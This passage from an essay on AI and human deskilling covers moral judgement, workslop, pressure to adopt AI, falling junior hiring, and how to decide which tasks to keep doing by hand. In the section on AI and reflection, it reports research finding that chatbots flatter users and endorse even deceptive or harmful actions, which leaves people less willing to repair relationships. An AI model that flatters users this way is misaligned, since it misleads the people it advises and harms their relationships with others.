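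It does much less to refute Vallor or Ferdman. Cash and colleagues don't discuss moral judgement, which seems more like a skill than like memory span, since people get better at it with experience and learn from their mistakes. They do describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun that comes a little closer. People learned about a topic from either an AI model or a Google search, then had to advise a friend about it without help. Those who had used AI gave shorter and less personal advice, and raters found it less helpful. Their advice may have been worse only because they had learned less about the topic.

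However, treating moral judgement as a skill also creates a problem for Vallor and Ferdman. Cash and colleagues suggest that people may lose only the skills they hand over. If so, a woman who lets AI write her apologies might get worse at writing them but still be just as good at noticing that a colleague is upset. Delegating one kind of task would weaken her whole character only if moral judgement were as easy to lose as a skill and as general as memory. Research on cognitive training gives little reason to expect it to be both.

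A more modest version of the worry avoids this problem. Apologising, breaking bad news and refusing a favour are different skills, but they all require imagining how someone else will react. Someone who delegates only her apologies still gets that practice from the other two. If she delegates all three, along with the advice she used to give her friends, she may get very little. This is Ferdman's cumulative worry, and Cash and colleagues' argument does not rule it out.

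There is very little direct evidence, though it would settle more than these analogies can. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual papers and narrative reviews dominate the work on moral deskilling. The Australian National University's research plan, *TWCF Project Description*, argues that the technology is too new and powerful for researchers to wait for a long-term study, and proposes experiments instead. Moral skill is also hard to measure. Researchers can count the adenomas a doctor finds, but they have no agreed way to score an apology. They could, however, ask the people who receive apologies.

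Vallor herself says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, and that the answer depends on how they use it. She recalls that in the 1920s some people feared the telephone would cut them off from one another and ruin their capacity for moral interaction. We don't yet have enough evidence to know whether the worry about AI is as exaggerated as that one.

### Delegating to save judgement

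Delegation could also improve people's judgement by leaving them less tired when they need to use it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) treats judgement as a limited resource that people use up during the day and recover with rest. In one example, a commander watching an enemy mobilise can handle the present threats, but if the enemy opens another front, she will face more decisions than she can make well. She might then let an autonomous system intercept incoming missiles so that she can think about everything else.

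Wood and Rebera argue that a person should use a system whose workings she can't inspect only if she would otherwise run out of judgement and neither a more predictable system nor another person can take on the work. They think this strict condition limits deskilling because people would rarely delegate. As a test, they suggest imagining a meter that runs from 100 (full judgement) down to 0. Someone who delegated a task and finished the day with the meter well above 0 didn't need to delegate it.

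The test seems too strict, since a commander with no judgement left at the end of the day can't deal with a surprise attack that night. A more serious problem is that people who want to save their judgement will tend to hand over the tasks that use the most of it, which are often the tasks that develop it. Apologising to her brother tires the analyst more than writing twenty routine emails, so the apology is the obvious thing to give to a chatbot on a tiring day. If she does this every time, she will get no practice at apologising. Wood and Rebera recognise that people may always hand over the same task first, and admit that they have no sure way to prevent it. They hope that people who reflect honestly on themselves will notice the decline.

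They also hope that people who lose technical skills will gain humanistic ones, such as judgement and self-knowledge. This is possible. Vallor notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work, and a nurse who no longer has to do heavy lifting may have more patience for a frightened patient. But it happens only if people use the attention they save for something that requires judgement. The analyst could let AI answer her routine emails and write to her brother while she still has some energy. That would probably be better for her judgement than refusing to use AI at all.

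### Whether AI can improve reflection

AI might also help people practise judgement. Vallor suggests systems that draw soldiers' attention to morally important features of a battlefield, or tell them how well their past decisions fit the standards of their profession. The analyst could write her own apology and ask a chatbot how her brother might read it. The chatbot might point out that she has apologised for his being upset but not for telling him so late. She would still have to decide whether that was fair and what to do about it. Cash and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people who use AI as a collaborator for feedback can do better later without it, though not on moral questions.

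But a chatbot may be too quick to take her side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or harm. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. Participants who discussed a real conflict with such a model also became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and keener to use the model again.

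A lack of practice can't explain this, because a skill doesn't fade in one conversation. This is a separate and much faster way for AI to worsen judgement, and it is hard to notice. Moore-Colyer, a journalist who reported on the research for Live Science, had spoken to people who took such questions to chatbots because they found them more neutral than their friends. Cheng told him that AI "makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people", although friction can be good for a relationship.

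Companies can train models to flatter less, so this isn't a permanent objection to asking AI for moral advice. But users may not reward them for it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A chatbot that told the analyst she had treated her brother badly might be more useful to her but less popular with users. She can partly protect herself by asking it to argue his side, or by asking a friend who knows them both.

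### Whether the argument needs a theory of the good life

Ferdman's claim that losing a capacity is always worrying rests on a theory she calls Developmental Perfectionism. It holds that people flourish by developing and using their human capacities in activities that yield things valuable in themselves, such as knowledge and friendship. Many philosophers reject such theories. Hedonists think a life goes well if it is pleasant, and others think it goes well if people get what they want. On either view, someone who happily follows an assistant's plans for forty years may have lost nothing. It can also seem presumptuous to tell a contented person that her life is worse because she doesn't plan enough of it herself.

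The theory matters most when AI's help is good. Ferdman argues that following an assistant's plan isn't as good as making one's own, even if the plan is excellent and fits the person's values. This claim is hard to justify unless using one's capacities is valuable in itself.

Sharma and colleagues use a less demanding standard. They think losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. By this standard, someone who has GPS is no worse off for losing the ability to navigate by the stars. But someone who can no longer tell when she has hurt her brother is worse off, because she can't act on her love for him if she doesn't know that anything is wrong. The standard assumes only that she has values and wants to live by them, so people can apply it without agreeing on what makes a life go well.

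Her brother also has a stake in this, because he relies on her to notice when she has let him down. He may not mind that a chatbot chose the words of her apology, if she meant them, but she can't ask it to write an apology for something she hasn't noticed. Even if she would be perfectly happy without the ability to notice, he would have reason to complain if she let herself lose it.

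## Who gets the time saved and who bears the costs

People other than the analyst's brother can also lose out when she hands work to AI. Suppose she lets AI write the whole weekly report and sends it unread, which saves her all four hours. If the report is good, she might go home at lunchtime, or her manager might notice she is free and give her something else to do. If it is bad, Tom, who orders stock for the shops, might have to stay three hours late to work out what really happened.

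| What becomes of the four hours | Analyst | Tom | Company | Hours gained overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | Gains 4 hours | No change | No change | 4 |
| More work | No change | No change | Gains 4 hours of work | 4 |
| Work pushed onto Tom | Gains 4 hours | Loses 3 hours | No change | 1 |

The total rises in every row, so we can't use it to judge whether Tom has a complaint. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Even the change in the last row passes this test, since the analyst could do three hours of Tom's ordering for him and keep an hour for herself. But the test doesn't require her to do this, and Tom still gets home late.

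The middle row is harder to judge. Her employer pays for her Fridays, and probably for the AI as well, so the employer has a good claim to the time. Her complaint would be stronger if the new work was more tiring than the old, or if she had worked out how to automate the report and got nothing for it. A freelancer who charges £160 a report, by contrast, keeps all four hours, at least until a competitor offers to do the job for £60.

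### More work instead of less

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye (2026), of the University of California, Berkeley, found that people often fill the hours AI saves them with more work, without being ordered to. They studied an American technology company with about 200 employees, from April to December 2025 according to heise online's *Study*. The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them, ITPro notes. Ye told Laura Counts in an interview that she was regularly on site, watching people work and sitting in on meetings. She and Ranganathan also did more than 40 interviews across the company, asking people what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before.

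The work grew in several ways. People took on tasks that used to belong to someone else, or that nobody would have tried. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the natural pauses in the day disappeared. They also kept several jobs going at once, such as reviewing code while AI agents worked in the background. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes one employee as saying, "You just work the same amount or even more."

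This evidence comes from one company, in a line of work where people may be unusually keen on AI, and the research is still in progress. The study had no comparison group, so some of the extra work might have come anyway. But Ye saw much of it happen and didn't rely only on what people remembered. She was also struck that employees talked about momentum when describing a particular task, but about being busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole.

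An employer might see all this as a success, but Ye argues that it may not last, because constant switching and too little rest can lead to bad judgement and mistakes. That's plausible, though the interviews don't measure it.

Fairness is also a problem, even if nobody burns out. Ye describes how extra effort gradually becomes the standard. If the analyst produces a second report in March because she is enjoying herself, her manager may expect two from everybody by September. A colleague who has to collect her children at five then has to meet a standard she had no part in setting. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employees felt unspoken pressure when they saw how much others were getting done.

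### Work that lands on someone else

Tom's problem is now called workslop, AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance the task needs. Liebscher, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Workslop*, surveyed 962 American full-time desk workers about it. Karl de Fine Licht (2026) reports in *AI Workslop* that 52.5% of them admitted sending work made with AI that they themselves thought was careless, poor or of little help, and 37.6% had received such work in the past month. Those who received it estimated that they each spent about 3.3 hours a month dealing with it, mostly reading, assessing and redoing it.

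Averaged over everyone in the survey, that is about an hour and a quarter a month, which is small beside the four hours a week the analyst saves. An economist adding up the gains and losses might reasonably ignore it, but the loss falls on only some people. In an office of 100 people like these, 38 would lose about 125 hours a month between them, and the other 62 would lose nothing. Recipients traced the bad work to about one in five of the colleagues they regularly worked with.

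These figures are rough. People can't reliably tell whether a colleague used AI, so they may blame AI for ordinary bad work. Senders who thought their work was fine won't have reported it, and someone who sent one hollow email in a year counts the same as someone who sent them daily.

Workslop passes between managers and staff as well as between coworkers. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions* describes an earlier survey of 1,150 American workers, in which 40% of workslop came from coworkers, 18% went from staff up to their managers, and some came down from managers. Workslop from managers can waste the most time. If a manager sends a vague AI-written memo to 30 people and each spends 20 minutes trying to understand it, she has used ten hours of their time to save perhaps one of her own.

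### When sending it is wrong

Tom might conclude that the analyst is lazy. De Fine Licht, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, thinks people draw this conclusion too quickly. Shirking means holding back effort, but whether something is workslop depends on the output and on whether AI was used to produce it. The same empty report can come from someone who never opened it or from someone who struggled for hours with an unfamiliar subject.

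He therefore starts from the harm to the recipient. The reason not to send workslop is stronger the more severe the harm is and the more easily the sender could have avoided it. It is weaker when the harm would have happened anyway, as when the analyst's instructions were so poor that a report written by hand would have been just as useless. He also holds that the reason not to harm someone is generally stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit, so the analyst can't justify taking an hour of Tom's time by saving an hour of her own.

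De Fine Licht's example is a worker who saves 30 minutes by sending unreviewed output that takes up an hour of a colleague's time. He says she can't justify this by pointing to net efficiency gains. But there are no net gains here, since together they lose half an hour, and almost anyone would condemn what she did. Tom's case is a better test of the principle, because the analyst gains four hours and Tom loses three. If de Fine Licht is right, she still wrongs Tom. I think she does, mainly because she could have read the report in an hour, spared him the evening and still saved three hours.

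On this account, sending workslop is wrong when it imposes substantial extra burdens that the sender could have prevented without too great a sacrifice. It can be permissible when the harm is minor, when the sender could hardly have avoided it, or when a team has agreed to share rough AI drafts. Such an agreement covers only the people who made it. A lawyer's colleagues may be happy to fix each other's drafts, but the client hasn't agreed to a court filing with an invented citation.

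De Fine Licht's most controversial claim is that workers are occasionally required to send workslop. The claim applies to a worker who faces serious harm, such as severe burnout or a breakdown across several important tasks, and who can't refuse the work or raise the problem with anyone. If a limited piece of AI output is the least harmful option left and doesn't put outsiders at grave risk, she may have a duty to produce it.

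Suppose the analyst is covering for two sick colleagues, and unless she finishes the payroll by five, nobody will be paid before Christmas. It seems right for her to let AI write the sales report. But she could add a line saying that nobody has checked it. Tom would know to treat the report with caution, and it would arguably stop being workslop, since it would no longer pass for finished work. Because the warning takes ten seconds to write, sending the report without one is rarely the least harmful option. She would have a duty to send real workslop only if admitting the problem were dangerous, for instance because her manager punished people who did.

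Liebscher and colleagues found that people sent more workslop when they didn't feel safe speaking up at work, when they trusted AI highly, when they had little say over how they used it, and when their employer encouraged them to use it. The survey measured all of these at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

### What managers and workers each control

A person can do something wrong without deserving much blame. As with overreliance, blame depends on what each person knew and controlled. De Fine Licht points out that workers usually decide whether to disclose their AI use and how much repair work to leave for others. Managers set deadlines, choose whether to reward speed or accuracy, and decide who gets training, who does which task and who has to do the repair work.

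AI also makes it easier to impose a burden without quite noticing. De Fine Licht cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025) in which people reported dice rolls and could cheat. They cheated much more when they could give a machine a vague goal than when they had to tell it exactly what to do. The analyst isn't being dishonest as they were, but "write the sales report" is also a vague goal, and she never has to tell herself that she is giving Tom three hours of work.

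When something goes wrong, the sender is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the report, while the manager who cut her time to five minutes isn't named. De Fine Licht applies Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to this situation, in which a human takes the blame for a failure that was partly outside her control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

He would mostly have organisations fix workloads, incentives and training, and reserve formal punishment for serious avoidable harm and for people who repeatedly push work onto colleagues for their own advantage. A manager acting on orders from above may deserve no blame and still be the only person who can change the deadline. But a company that punishes no one may leave Tom staying late every Friday, so Tom needs a way to send a bad report back.

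### Whether people choose to use AI

The argument from efficiency relies on adults being free to hand over work they dislike. Many people use AI at work, but this does not prove that they prefer to. Ghosh and colleagues argue that people often describe the adoption of chatbots as a choice when pressure from employers and markets is making it normal.

Competition alone can lead people to adopt AI even when they would all prefer that nobody used it. Two analysts, for example, might both enjoy working out why sales fell and prefer that neither of them used AI. They are competing for one promotion. If one starts using AI, she will produce more and probably get it, so the other has to use AI too. Both then have the same chance of promotion as before, but they have lost the part of the job they liked. A survey of AI use would count them both as users and miss that preference.

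An employer can also apply the pressure directly. If a manager sets a target for how often staff use AI, an analyst who writes better reports by hand may still get a poor review and eventually lose her job. If she then uses AI, that shows only that she wants to keep the job. Her agreement gives the employer permission to change how she works, but it doesn't show that she thinks the terms are fair, because she had no good way to refuse.

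However, competition has always worked like this. A baker who prefers to knead by hand has to compete with one who has bought a mixer, and customers get cheaper bread. If the two bakers agreed to avoid mixers, they would be forming a cartel. The two analysts would like a similar agreement, and the managers who need sales reports could fairly object to it. If AI cuts the price of a good report to £60, a freelancer who used to charge £160 has no right to make her clients keep paying that. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that people kept finding work and real wages rose through earlier waves of new technology, though they add that each wave was different.

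I find this reply convincing where customers can judge what they are buying. If they don't like a machine-made loaf, they can go back to the other baker. The reply is weaker for a report whose mistakes take months to show, because a rival can then win by skipping the checks. It also doesn't justify targets for using AI. Competition rewards better or cheaper results, and an employer who wanted those could measure them and let the analyst choose her tools. Lower prices help a displaced worker only as a customer. The Bolton weavers could buy cheaper cloth, but they had lost most of their wages.

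Some people do use AI willingly. The employees Ye watched were free to choose whether to use it, at least at the start, and many of the developers in METR's second experiment avoided doing some tasks without it. Counting users doesn't show the difference between these people and the two reluctant analysts. It would be more informative to ask people what they would choose if their colleagues had to make the same choice.

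### Who pays to train the next expert

Firms have usually paid beginners to do simple work while they learned harder work. If AI does the simple work, firms may no longer find it worthwhile to pay beginners while they learn, even if the beginners are as promising as ever.

Suppose the analyst's company pays a junior £30,000 a year, and she takes three years to learn the job. Before AI, she gathered figures that would otherwise have cost the company £25,000 a year, so training her cost £5,000 a year, or £15,000 in total. Now AI can gather the figures for £1,000 a year. Her doing it saves only £1,000 a year, so training her costs £29,000 a year, or £87,000 in total.

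Suppose also that once trained she will be worth £120,000 more than her pay over the following years, but there is an even chance she will leave for a rival as soon as she has learned the job. On average the company gets £60,000 back, which was enough to justify spending £15,000 but isn't enough to justify £87,000. Training her would still be worth it if we counted the benefit to whichever company ends up employing her, but no company has a reason to count a rival's gain. Each would rather hire her after another firm has trained her.

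The market might correct this, because as experts become scarce their pay will rise, and young people will be more willing to pay for their own training by accepting lower wages. In the example, the company would break even if the junior accepted £21,000 a year instead of £30,000. But that is less than Britain's minimum wage for a full-time adult job, and even where such a salary was legal, only people with other money to live on could accept it. The correction would also be slow, because a shortage that appears in ten years' time would take several more years to fix.

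There may be no shortage of experts. If AI can do an expert's work equally well by the time a trainee would have finished training, the company was right to save its money. Nobody knows how likely this is for a given job, so a firm that stops training is taking a risk. If a shortage does come, much of the harm will fall on later clients and managers, who had no say in the decision. The managers who made it may have retired. Today's experts could gain from a shortage because it would make their skills more valuable. This is a problem because they are also the people best placed to see it coming.

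Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, sees the same division in software. He told Communications of the ACM that AI speeds up senior engineers but can harm younger ones, who benefit from working with senior engineers. "Over time, we risk losing future knowledge and expertise," he said.

### What has happened to entry-level jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have the most detailed American evidence on whether firms are already hiring fewer beginners. They use payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for other firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and compare the top two fifths with the rest.

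Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks more than to support their work.

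This is what we would expect if AI were taking over beginners' tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what new graduates know, than at knowledge from experience. But they do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

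Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Its effect is hard to separate from that of AI because the jobs AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied both, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements. When they looked at AI and remote work separately, the two seemed to have similar effects. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen about five percentage points more in occupations with high exposure to either one than in those with low exposure. When they analyzed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to tell from zero.

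Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for remote work, and the gap they found persisted. They measured the number of young people in work, using payroll data that run further into 2026, while Lambert and Schindler measured the share of juniors among new hires. Peter Cappelli, who studies management at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler hadn't persuaded him because their measures of remote work were very indirect and their measures of AI even more so. His objection about remote work seems too strong, as Lambert and Schindler got similar results when they looked at how many people actually worked from home.

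Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, estimate that remote work can explain 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young American graduates. They think it makes managers reluctant to hire beginners, who are harder to train and mentor at a distance. But the comparison with AI covers 2022 to 2024, when AI was much less capable, and Harrington told Michigan Public (2026) that the story could change over the next few years.

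The newest figures don't show such a change so far. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks at June, July and August 2026, because unemployment among new graduates is highest in summer. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people who hadn't been to college. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

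Fairlie and Wu's result and the payroll data conflict less than they may seem to. A graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and becomes a teacher counts as employed, but she won't be a senior programmer in ten years. Unemployment is the better measure of how badly young people are doing now, but the supply of future experts depends more on how many beginners enter each occupation, and the payroll data suggest that fewer are entering the exposed ones. I think AI is probably responsible for part of that, since the gap has kept growing and is largest where AI replaces tasks, but nobody yet knows how much.

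The remote-work explanation should worry anyone concerned about training almost as much. If Emanuel and colleagues are right, firms are avoiding beginners because teaching them has become harder, and AI leaves the same firms with fewer simple tasks to give them. These two problems could easily make each other worse. Since 2017 Britain has charged large employers a levy of 0.5% of their pay bill, mainly to fund apprenticeships. A levy like this makes companies that have stopped training juniors help pay for training at companies that still do it, and it can work even if nobody knows whether AI or remote work discouraged them.

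## How to decide which tasks to keep doing by hand

A levy can pay for training, but someone still has to decide which skills are worth keeping. Each of the arguments about failure, checking, duty, lost skills and character leads to a different test. The tests are easiest to compare when applied to the same four tasks: spelling, writing a first draft, reading a medical scan and writing a letter of condolence.

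| Reason to keep doing it by hand | Spelling | First draft | Scan | Condolence letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone needs the skill when the tool fails | Hardly ever | Sometimes | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Someone needs it to check the tool | A little | Yes | Yes | Mainly knowledge of the people |
| The person owes someone her own effort | No | Depends who asked for it | No | Yes |
| The loss is hard to reverse | No | If she never learned | If a whole profession loses it | The skill no, the occasion yes |
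| The skill supports autonomy or democracy | Barely | Yes, for a learner | No | Probably |

### Applying the tests

Whether people need a skill when the tool fails depends mostly on whether the work can wait. A doctor treating a suspected stroke has to know quickly whether the scan shows bleeding, because a drug that dissolves clots can kill a patient who is bleeding. A hospital therefore needs someone on every shift who can read that scan when the AI is down. A first draft or a condolence letter can usually wait until morning. Bad spelling doesn't hold up the work, since people can read a note with three misspelt words.

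The skill needed to check AI's work varies by task. Someone who can't spell "diarrhoea" can usually recognise the correct spelling, so checking spelling takes little skill. Checking a draft takes more, because its worst fault may be an omission, which a person who hasn't thought about the subject won't notice. A doctor who checks AI's reading of a scan needs nearly all the skill of reading one. Checking a condolence letter depends more on knowing the people than on knowing how to write, since only someone who knew the dead man could tell that he hated the fishing trips it praises.

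The widow values the letter because a friend sat down and thought about her husband, rather than for its prose, so the friend owes her some effort of his own. He can still get help with the wording. If he is writing in his second language, for example, AI can fix his grammar without reducing the thought he puts into the letter. A doctor, by contrast, owes her patient an accurate reading, and he gains nothing from her working unaided if she misses a tumour. Drafts fall between these two cases. A manager usually just wants the report, while an editor who asked for a particular reviewer's opinion wants that reviewer to form one.

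People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so an adult who has let her spelling go could probably recover it, as could a radiologist who is out of practice. But a country that had stopped training radiologists would need years to replace them, and would need some radiologists left to teach. Someone who has AI write a condolence letter can relearn how to write one, but will have missed the chance to write that letter personally.

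The harder a skill is to regain, the more reason there is to be careful about handing the task over. If the skill is easy to regain, a person can hand the task over for six months, try it by hand again, and take it back if she dislikes the result. Being hard to regain doesn't make a skill valuable, though, since permanently losing a useless skill wouldn't matter.

### Fundamental skills

The test of autonomy and democracy comes from a 2026 conference paper, *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*. It starts from a contrast: few people would object to a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator, but it seems wrong to let a language model decide whom to date or to rely on it for a first academic essay.

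The paper explains the difference by arguing that people should avoid losing fundamental skills, those that make up individual or collective autonomy. Some are general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, and others are skills communities need to reach and maintain democratic decisions. The paper also includes skills that AI can't simulate at all, such as moral thinking and making decisions based on values.

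It gives four arguments of unequal strength. One is that losing these skills creates an unhealthy dependence. Most people depend on a dentist, but they can still judge whether the dentist is any good and find another. Someone who can't make decisions without AI can no longer decide on their own whether to keep trusting it.

Another argument is that if an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics, hit people who could no longer decide anything without AI, they would be helpless when they had the most decisions to make. This supports emergency planning more than it supports writing essays by hand, because such a disaster would also make it useful to know how to purify water, read a map and do long division, and none of these skills looks fundamental in the paper's sense.

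The paper also appeals to autonomy's value in itself. Many people would want to choose their own partner even if a machine would choose better, though a hedonist needn't agree.

The last argument rests on the right to an open future, an idea the philosopher Joel Feinberg developed in 1980. He thought adults should leave a child able to choose among many kinds of life when she grows up. A girl who never learns to weigh an argument can't simply decide at thirty to become a judge. Adults have already made many such choices, so this argument applies mainly to children, and for them it is probably the best of the four.

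The claim that AI can't simulate moral thinking is the weakest part of the theory. Chatbots already give moral advice that many people find persuasive, and a list of skills to protect shouldn't depend on what AI can't do in a given year. The argument for writing the condolence letter without AI doesn't rely on this claim, because the widow would want her friend's own thoughts even if AI could imitate them perfectly.

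### Where the tests disagree

The tests roughly agree that most adults can safely leave spelling to a machine, but they conflict over reading scans and writing condolence letters. The risk that the machine will fail and the need to check its work are strong reasons to keep the skill of reading scans, although that skill contributes almost nothing to most people's autonomy. The case for writing one's own condolence letters depends only weakly on those reasons, and more on what the writer owes the widow and perhaps on the value of practising moral judgement.

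The reasons for doing tasks by hand call for different things, so it would be a mistake to count how many tests a task passes. To prepare for failures, a hospital needs a few people on each shift who can read scans, and the other doctors can forget how. The widow needs a letter from this particular friend, so it doesn't help that others can still write one. Nearly everyone needs to practise autonomy, but people can drop any single task if they use the same capacities elsewhere.

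So whether to write a first draft by hand depends on the writer. A student drafting her first essay is learning to build an argument, a skill she will need in any job. The sales analyst has already written hundreds of reports, and her main reason to draft some herself is that someone at the company must be able to tell when AI's explanation is wrong.

The hardest conflicts arise within a single task. A doctor owes today's patient the best reading available, but patients in ten years will need doctors who have practised. If the doctor reads the scan before looking at the AI's reading, today's patient loses nothing except some of the doctor's time. This does not work when AI is used during the procedure, as in colonoscopy, because a doctor who practises without it may miss something it would have marked.

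### What people say they want

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want AI to do if it could do them completely. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area. In most answers, people wanted AI to do part of the task. They wanted it to do the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%.

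People most often chose complete handover for communication (25.3%). They were most likely to refuse AI altogether for mental health and emotional support (31.8%) and least likely to do so for learning (9.7%). People wanted AI to do more if they trusted it more, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling, though the link with worry was much weaker.

When asked how AI should do the work, people often wanted it both to act on its own and to help them. Wheeler and colleagues describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Some answers fit this description, such as one from a person who wanted AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or control, so the preference may be less common than the phrase suggests.

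We also can't infer much about condolences from the communication figure, because the five tasks in that area were drafting everyday messages, translating, summarising conversations, making appointments and dealing with customer service. Someone who is happy to let AI handle a dispute with an airline may still want to write a condolence letter without it.

Preferences are a good guide when a task affects only the person doing it and she knows what she is giving up. This survey didn't establish that respondents knew what they were giving up. Its questions covered fulfilment but not losing skills, and respondents, who were mostly keen on AI already, were judging imaginary services. Few of them refused AI for learning, which is a warning because the evidence of harm is strongest there. That doesn't prove they were mistaken, since someone who wants AI to do "a moderate amount" of her language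 practice may want it to act as a tutor.

Preferences can also change with use. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, perhaps because it had worked well or because doing without it now felt harder. The survey also asked only the people handing over the work, though others have an interest in the decision. A patient, for example, has an interest in whether his doctor can still read a scan, even if she would prefer to leave it to AI.

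### Answering before AI does

One remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can continue. The analyst's software could hide the AI's explanation for a fall in sales until she had typed her own. She could then compare the two, and if they differed, she would have a reason to look again.

The evidence is mixed on whether forcing functions, which make people think before accepting an AI's answer, reduce automation bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that they do so more reliably than explanations when people make a single decision. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. But three forcing functions failed to reduce bias in an experiment where 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard,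 who may need the help most.

The kind of question reviewers are asked also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth was asked no questions.

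The paper gives only weak support for asking people to look for assumptions. People who did so accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They did clearly better than those who answered what-if questions, but their advantage over people who were given no questions could be due to chance. A second analysis links the assumptions questions to less accurate reviews, but it also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded the results backwards.

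Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, but those who answered them did worse. A company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

These experiments tested whether people catch errors, not whether they keep their skills. The chess experiment is better evidence about skills, because players learned much more when they had to choose a move before seeing the best one. If the analyst spends ten minutes a week on her own explanation, she will use less than eight of the 138 hours that AI saves her each year. The report shouldn't get worse, since she still sees AI's version, though she may sometimes stick with a wrong guess because she made it first.

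### Practising without AI

Airlines have the most developed rules for keeping people practised at tasks that machines usually do. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert from the American aviation regulator, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival, and potentially for the entire flight. The captain decides each time, based on weather, traffic, tiredness and the crew's experience.

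The FAA later gave fuller guidance in *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is not legally binding. It warns that airlines may weaken pilots' skills by requiring too much automation. It recommends practice in simulators, regular tests of manual flying, and a plan for pilots who return after an absence.

The guidance is less definite about how much practice pilots need. Both documents advise airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA drew on studies of accidents and incidents, which are good evidence that weak manual skills can be dangerous but don't show how many hours of practice would prevent that danger. An industry working group told the FAA that mental flying skills "erode quickly if not practiced", citing the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, but that study couldn't measure how quickly skills fade.

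Suppose the analyst writes six reports a year entirely by hand. This takes 18 extra hours, or 13% of the time AI saves her. The reports may also contain more errors. If each one explains ten changes in sales, and she gets 80% right where AI gets 95%, the six reports will contain about twelve wrong explanations instead of three. She could catch many of these by comparing her version with AI's before sending it, which takes a little longer but means fewer errors reach the managers.

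She could also practise only the part that matters. *Who's Flying the Plane?* (Schooling, 2026) recounts how Warren Vanderburgh, an American Airlines captain, taught pilots in the 1990s to choose among levels of automation and to step down a level when necessary. The FAA likewise encourages pilots to fly with different systems switched off. If gathering figures used to take three of the analyst's four hours, she can keep leaving that to AI and work out the explanation herself, so the practice will take very little of her time.

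Doctors can practise without AI on old scans with known results, which puts no patients at risk, much as pilots use simulators. Practising on real patients is riskier. If AI raises detection in colonoscopy from 28.4% to 34%, which is a hopeful assumption, doctors who examined 100 patients without it would miss growths in five or six whom AI would have helped. Hospitals already let trainees treat patients under supervision because future patients benefit, but they should count these misses before making examinations without AI routine.

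### Unaided examinations

An exam without AI shows whether someone has a skill, which their ordinary work may no longer reveal. It might also motivate them to practise, but the evidence for this is weaker. The Turkish and Chinese students all faced regular exams without AI, and many still let AI do their practice for them. Exams seem better at revealing a problem than at fixing it, so when students do badly, someone has to change how they practise.

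People can also learn to pass the exam without learning the job. The FAA warns that familiar, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill, and recommends including unexpected situations as well. For the analyst, that would mean explaining sales figures she had not seen before, including some with an unusual cause.

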